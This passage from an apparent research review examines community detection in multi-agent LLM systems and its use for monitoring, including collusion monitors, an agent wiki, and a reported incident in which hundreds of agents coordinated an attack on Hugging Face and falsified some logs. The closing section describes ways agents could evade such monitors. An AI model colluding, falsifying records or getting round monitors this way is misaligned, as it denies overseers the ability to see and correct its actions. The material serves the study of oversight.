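The allowance for overlap made little difference, because almost every agent belonged to a single community in most versions. The communities corresponded to shared reading. On average, 40.6% of the agents in a community read a given artifact from that community, compared with 6.0% of agents outside it. The study interprets this as collective memory. But some of the difference follows from the design, because exchanging an artifact adds 5 to an edge's weight, and agents that live near each other meet more often and come across the same artifacts. Comparing members with outsiders that had passed equally close to the artifact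 would show how much the community itself matters.

Agents in the same community can also be assigned different roles, like the planner, coders and reviewer of a software team. In the logs, one artifact assigned safety to an agent called being2, planning to being0 and exploration to being1, according to their personalities, and all three were in the same community. The artifact shows that an agent proposed this division of labour, but the language model had to judge from the logs of what the others did afterwards whether they followed it.

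In one version, agents could write artifacts but not read them. These runs had 16.6 communities on average, more than any other version, and the language model found less division of labour and less collective memory in them. The researchers conclude that shared artifacts hold larger communities together. The drop in collective memory supports this, but the higher number of communities could also be due to longer runs. Populations in this version survived for 2,251 steps on average, against 1,671 in the standard version. The graph includes every agent that ever lived, so longer runs contain more generations and might have more communities for that reason alone. Counting communities over equal periods would control for run length.

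The researchers changed the artifacts and the food supply only for whole populations. To test whether a community is a functional module, one could remove its members halfway through a run and see whether a specific activity stops, such as keeping a map of food up to date. As a control, one could remove the same number of equally active agents from different communities.

### Splitting along assigned labels

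Del Giudice and colleagues tested whether communities correspond to a property they controlled. Each group had 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of openly available language models. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In the other, they repeatedly voted to exclude a member, which required about two-thirds of the votes. In every round, each agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two others of its choice. Agents gained nothing by favouring their own model family.

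The experimenters varied only what the agents were told about each other. Some groups saw no labels, some saw each agent's true model family, and some saw false labels, shuffled so that no agent had its own family's name. After each run, they built the graph of matching votes, divided it with Louvain and calculated the AMI between the communities and the labels. The table gives averages over 50 runs for groups with equal numbers from each family.

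| Game and group size | No labels, compared with true families | True labels | False labels, compared with labels shown | False labels, compared with true families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election, 9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Election, 12 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Election, 25 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Exclusion, 9 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
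| Exclusion, 25 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The false labels provide the best evidence, because the last two columns compare the same communities, from the same runs, with the labels shown and with the true families. In the exclusion game with 12 agents, their AMI was 0.58 with the labels shown and 0.03 with the true families, so the agents were following the labels, not recognizing models like themselves. Comparing groups with and without labels is weaker evidence, because groups with labels took longer to decide and the extra votes in their graphs might have made the communities clearer. Colour names also worked as labels, so the reputation of the model families can't be the only cause.

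An edge's weight in the graph is the number of matching votes, so two agents that often write to each other can have a heavy edge even if they seldom agree. To address this, Del Giudice and colleagues added a second measure, the rate of agreement per contact, and compared pairs with the same label to pairs with different labels. They required both measures to pass permutation tests, in which they reshuffled the labels among the agents. All 24 experiments in the two games with model-family labels passed, and none of the 12 without labels did.

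The true families did pass in two experiments with false labels, but the way the labels were assigned explains this. Those groups had four agents from one family, three from another and two from a third. If every agent has to get a wrong label and each label has to be used as often as before, all the members of one family must get the same label. Communities that follow the labels then partly match the families too.

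Labels also made the groups worse at their tasks. Elections took about 1.4 times as many rounds and 1.8 times as many tokens as in groups without labels. With 12 agents, labels lowered the success rate by 14% in elections and by 39% in the exclusion game. In another experiment, agents discussed difficult science questions and elected a leader to answer for the group. Labelled groups again split along the labels and gave about 10% fewer correct answers.

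These communities are real in the sense that changing the labels changes them, but they are not functional modules. The games had no separate jobs to divide, and the splits interfered with the group's only job. The experiments covered small groups and simple games, so agents that have work to divide may rely less on labels.

### Communities as an input

Some simulations use community detection as a step in the simulation itself rather than to analyse the results. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen et al., 2026) simulates a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds. Two families have six members each, and the other six agents have no relatives. At the start of every round, the Louvain algorithm divides the agents into communities according to how close they feel to each other on a five-point scale. The agents in each community then discuss how to divide the work, pool what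 they produce and share it out.

The program creates these communities, so their existence is not a finding. They also influence the results, because agents make their proposals inside their own community. Whenever Louvain puts the two families in different communities, few or no proposals can pass between them. In one version, only 6.9% of proposals went between the families, although cross-family pairs make up 23.5% of all pairs. Ji and colleagues interpret this as cooperation weakening with social distance, but the restriction on proposals could also lower the share.

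By contrast, Del Giudice and colleagues ran Louvain only after their games had finished, so it could not affect how the agents voted. Ji and colleagues could separate the two effects by also running the village with random communities in each round. If relatives still favoured each other's proposals when randomly grouped with strangers, the preference would come from the agents, not the partition.

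## Can detected modules help to monitor an AI system?

Monitoring requires less of a module than explanation does. An operator could use a community's activity to detect a behaviour if the two reliably occurred together, even if the community didn't cause the behaviour. The danger is that this link may break, because the system could produce the behaviour without the community becoming active.

An operator could watch three things:

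- **Activity.** A module for writing code might become active in a conversation about recipes.
- **Boundaries.** The operator could partition this week's messages between agents and use AMI to compare the result with last week's.
- **Crossings.** Agents that write code might start exchanging messages with the agents that are supposed to review it independently. Recognizing this as a problem takes a rule about who may talk to whom, which a partition cannot supply.

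In a single network, module boundaries based on weights can move only when someone trains the network further. Even then, a large change in the weights may not be important, since fine-tuning a community of matrices matched to a task changed the weights most but gave no clear advantage.

### Two teams with a growing tie

Suppose two teams have three agents each. Every pair within a team has a tie of weight 1, and one agent in each team shares a tie of weight w. The total weight is 6 + w and each team has half of the total degree, so the teams' modularity is

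Q = 6/(6 + w) − 1/2

The main alternative puts the two linked agents in their own group and leaves the other two pairs as separate groups. This division has a modularity of 4w/(6 + w)².

| w | Share of weight between teams | Modularity of the teams | Modularity with the linked agents in their own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
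| 6 | 50% | 0 | 0.17 |

The best partition changes when w reaches about 3.2, so an operator who looks only for a new partition would see nothing until the tie had more than tripled. The modularity of the original teams falls steadily from the start, so tracking it would give an earlier warning.

Suppose instead that the same weight of 6 is spread evenly over all nine pairs of agents from different teams. Each of these ties has a weight of 0.67, less than a tie within a team, so an alarm for unusually heavy ties would miss the change. The modularity of the teams is again 0, and no other division of the agents has a higher modularity.

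If the operator already knows the teams, counting the messages between them would catch both cases without community detection. Detection is more useful when nobody has a reliable list of teams, or when agents may have formed groups that aren't on the list. None of these measures shows why the traffic grew. The two linked agents could be colluding or fixing a fault that affects both teams.

### Monitors for groups of agents

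*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that represents a multi-agent system as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool uses as edges. Before the system runs, the monitor reads the system's configuration and maps the interactions that the design allows. A language model then lists normal sequences of steps and likely attack sequences, and security experts correct the list. While the system runs, the monitor checks each node for misbehaviour, each edge for manipulative content, and each path against the listed attacks.

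He and colleagues tested it on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. It detected the attacks they staged in both, such as an email that tricked the assistant into forwarding a malicious message. The tests were case studies and did not measure detection or false-alarm rates. Harmful emails could follow the same route through the graph as harmless ones, so the monitor had to examine content as well as structure. He and colleagues note that treating every unexpected path as an attack would cause many false alarms.

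SentinelAgent doesn't look for communities, because its boundaries come from the system's design. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, do use them, to look for agents that secretly work together to mislead a group. An auditing agent labels each message as support, questioning or information. The monitor then searches the graph of supportive messages for overlapping communities and gives each community C a suspicion score:

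score = α × loyalty + (1 − α) × aggression

Loyalty is the average weight of support from one member to another. Aggression is the average weight of questioning from a member to an outsider. The default α is 0.5.

For example, suppose two agents out of five endorse each other three times each, and each questions every outsider once. If the weights are message counts, loyalty is 3, aggression is 1 and the score is 2. Two honest agents who both spotted the same mistake could behave this way and get the same score.

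The monitor therefore gives suspicious agents a second test of multiple-choice questions designed to expose colluders. One asks what the agent would do if a colleague criticized its schedule, with answers ranging from thanking the colleague to organizing a joint rebuttal. If an agent fails, the system permanently cuts its outgoing connections.

In the main experiments, five agents, two of them attackers, worked on questions about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The table gives the range of average detection accuracy across three language models and three kinds of attack.

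| Monitor | What it uses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDefense | Language models that judge the text | 53.9% to 78.9% |
| G-safeguard | A neural network trained on interaction graphs | 70.5% to 86.0% |
| GroupGuard | Graph scores, then test questions | 71.2% to 88.0% |

GroupGuard never led G-safeguard by more than 2.4 percentage points, and G-safeguard was ahead in one of the nine combinations. GroupGuard's main advantage is that it needs no training examples.

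The communities may have contributed little to this result. When attackers tried to create a false consensus, graph monitoring alone had an accuracy of 63.4%, and adding the test questions raised it to 83.2%. If accuracy counts individual agents, calling every agent innocent would score 60%. The clique-based method that Tao and colleagues cite is also poorly suited to finding two attackers. If it builds communities from triangles, two agents cannot form a community by themselves. If it builds them from single edges, it returns the connected pieces of the graph, so one supportive message to an honest agent would put that agent in the attackers' group.

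The published rule for detecting attacks on a single victim is also puzzling. One condition is that the victim is questioned at least two standard deviations more than the group's average. Among five agents, no value can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, yet Tao and colleagues report nearly the same accuracy with thresholds of three and four. Presumably the program works differently from the description, or calculates the average over something other than the five agents.

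They also report good results for groups of 20 agents. However, the three accuracies they give for the defended groups, 83.2%, 85.4% and 88.0%, are identical to the detection accuracies for one model in groups of five. This could be a copying error, so the evidence that the method works in larger groups is weak.

### When colluders are rare

Tao and colleagues report precision (the share of flagged agents that are attackers) and recall (the share of attackers that the monitor flags). For false-consensus attacks on general-knowledge questions, precision was 78.3% and recall was 88.8%. With 400 attackers among 1,000 agents, the monitor would flag about 355 attackers and 98 of the 600 honest agents, a false-alarm rate of about 16%. The same calculation for their other combinations of attack and subject gives rates between 7% and 20%.

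In most real systems, far fewer than 40% of agents would be colluding. Suppose 1 in 1,000 are, and the monitor's error rates stay the same. Among 100,000 agents, it would flag 89 of the 100 colluders and about 16,400 honest agents, so about one flagged agent in 185 would be a colluder. For half of the flagged agents to be colluders, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. Cutting off every flagged agent would do far more harm than good, but the monitor could still help to choose which logs to read first.

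### Thousands of agents on a wiki

A more basic problem with real logs is that a badly designed test can find coordination in any data. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed a small German wiki that thousands of agents used as a message board for about six weeks in mid-2026. The agents described themselves as OpenAI models doing web research. Investigators from the Nightingale Collective had already documented how the agents passed answers to one another.

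Murtuza collected pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours of each other and counted how many came from two different agents. Murtuza then shuffled the agents' names among the edits and counted again. If agents coordinated, the real data should contain more pairs from different agents than the shuffled data.

The first version of the test would have found coordination even if every agent had ignored all the others, because the program removed pairs from the same agent before the test began. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, so the real data had to score 100%. Shuffling the names gave some pairs the same name and lowered the score. The p-value was therefore 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles.

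The corrected test kept pairs made by the same agent as well as pairs made by different agents. Different agents made 24,052 of the 27,162 pairs (88.55%), a significantly smaller share than in the shuffled data. Agents were more likely than chance to edit the same page several times in a row.

The agents may still have worked together. Murtuza found language typical of relaying information in 4,320 edits, 31.6% of the total. An earlier search for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33, because the agents used their own vocabulary, including "relay" and "cohort". At least 53 agents also restored pages that a human moderator had deleted.

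The pair test could hardly have detected this cooperation. It covered 606 agents, and if they had all made the same number of edits, about 99.8% of shuffled pairs would come from different agents. Coordination could raise that figure by at most 0.2 percentage points, while ordinary editing sessions could lower it by much more. Murtuza also warns that the test has limited power.

The corrected test left out eight busy pages, such as the front page. Including them raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and the share of pairs from different agents to 95.17%. If every shared page counts as a tie, the front page alone, which 342 agents edited, connects 58,311 pairs of agents, while a page with five editors connects only ten.

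Murtuza linked agents that edited the same pages into a network but did not divide it into communities. If the network included the busy pages, its communities might mostly show who had visited the front page. But excluding the front page from every analysis would be a mistake, because the agents and the moderator fought over it repeatedly. Murtuza therefore excluded the busy pages only from analyses that their traffic would distort. Another option is to reduce the weight of ties from busy pages, as Price and colleagues did for forums on Moltbook.

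### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

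METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed events largely by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. It also sorted messages by type and subject. Tracing is a simple use of an interaction graph, since it follows edges from one agent to the next. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with a single coordinator, directly or through other agents.

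The 24,778 messages that METR classified as targeted could serve as edges for community detection. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams and others joined larger projects, so there are plausible groups to look for. On 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board moved to the attack. Daily graphs might show separate projects merging into one, which would help test whether changes in module boundaries can give a warning.

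A much simpler alarm, triggered by any message between two agents, would have worked earlier. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, so the correct interaction graph had no edges.

OpenAI had seen some of this behaviour before the attack. It reports that on 27 June, staff investigating an alert found agents in an evaluation using an earlier improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the communication. A map of communities might have made the scale of the activity easier to see, but the main failure was in how people responded to what staff had already found.

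### Modules inside a single network

To monitor a language model by its modules, an operator would first record each module's average activity on many ordinary texts. The monitor would then compare each module's activity on new texts with its average and raise an alarm when a module is unusually active.

With many modules, some will be unusually active by chance. Suppose there are 300 modules whose activities are independent and normally distributed. An alarm triggered by any module more than three standard deviations above its average would go off on about a third of ordinary texts. With a threshold of five standard deviations, it would go off on about one text in 12,000. Real activations often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the true rates could be much higher.

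The obvious alternative to monitoring a module is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations whose weights are learned from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. A module's average activity is also a weighted sum, with the same weight for every neuron in the module and zero for all others. A probe could learn those weights too, so with enough good examples it should do at least as well. A module might do better when examples are scarce, because there are fewer weights to learn, or when nobody knows what behaviour to look for.

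Averaging activations across a module makes a small change shared by all its neurons easier to detect, but it can hide a large change in a single neuron. In a module of 40 neurons that vary independently, if every neuron's activation rises by half a standard deviation, the module's average rises by more than three of its own standard deviations. If one neuron's activation rises by eight standard deviations and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 1.3. A probe trained on that one neuron would easily detect the second change.

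Of the language-model studies, Yu and colleagues' comes closest to testing such a monitor. Their classifier predicted a request's category from the average activity of each module. But they compared it only with classifiers based on other ways of grouping neurons, so it is unclear whether grouping helps at all. A fair test would add a probe trained on individual neurons and another trained on random groups. It would also need to predict something harder, since an operator can usually tell that a request is about programming by reading it.

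Limited coverage is another problem. The communities that Shilov and colleagues detected explained only a small share of predictions, and their method has the most trouble with rare behaviour, which safety monitors often need to detect.

A module can also help operators detect harmful behavior without being a safe way to correct it. In Arora and colleagues' study, low influence of the "medication safety deflection" cluster was associated with harmful medical advice, so it could have served as a warning. But removing the cluster stopped that advice, so an operator who strengthened it to make the model safer might have made the advice worse.

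### Evading the monitor

Agents that know how a monitor works may be able to evade it without changing their plans. In the example with two teams, modularity falls from 0.36 to 0 as the tie between the teams grows from 1 to 6. If the agents also send six times as many messages within their teams, modularity returns to 0.36. An operator who also tracked the number of messages between teams would still see that number rise sixfold.

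Agents could also avoid that count by passing information through a shared file or an assistant that everyone uses. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might imitate harmless interactions or add noise to the graph.

The logs may be wrong. METR found that a small share of the agents' communication took place outside the main message board, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained records the agents had falsified, all in small-scale tests. One agent also accidentally impersonated another. If agents can choose their own names, one agent may appear as several nodes, or several agents as one. Records kept by a system the agents cannot alter would make the graph more reliable, although they would still omit any channel the operator doesn't know about.

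A single network can evade a monitor without any intention to do so. If developers train a model to keep a suspicious module inactive, training may move the same computation to other neurons. The monitor would then show an improvement even though the behaviour continued. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor out of training and by testing the behaviour directly after each update.
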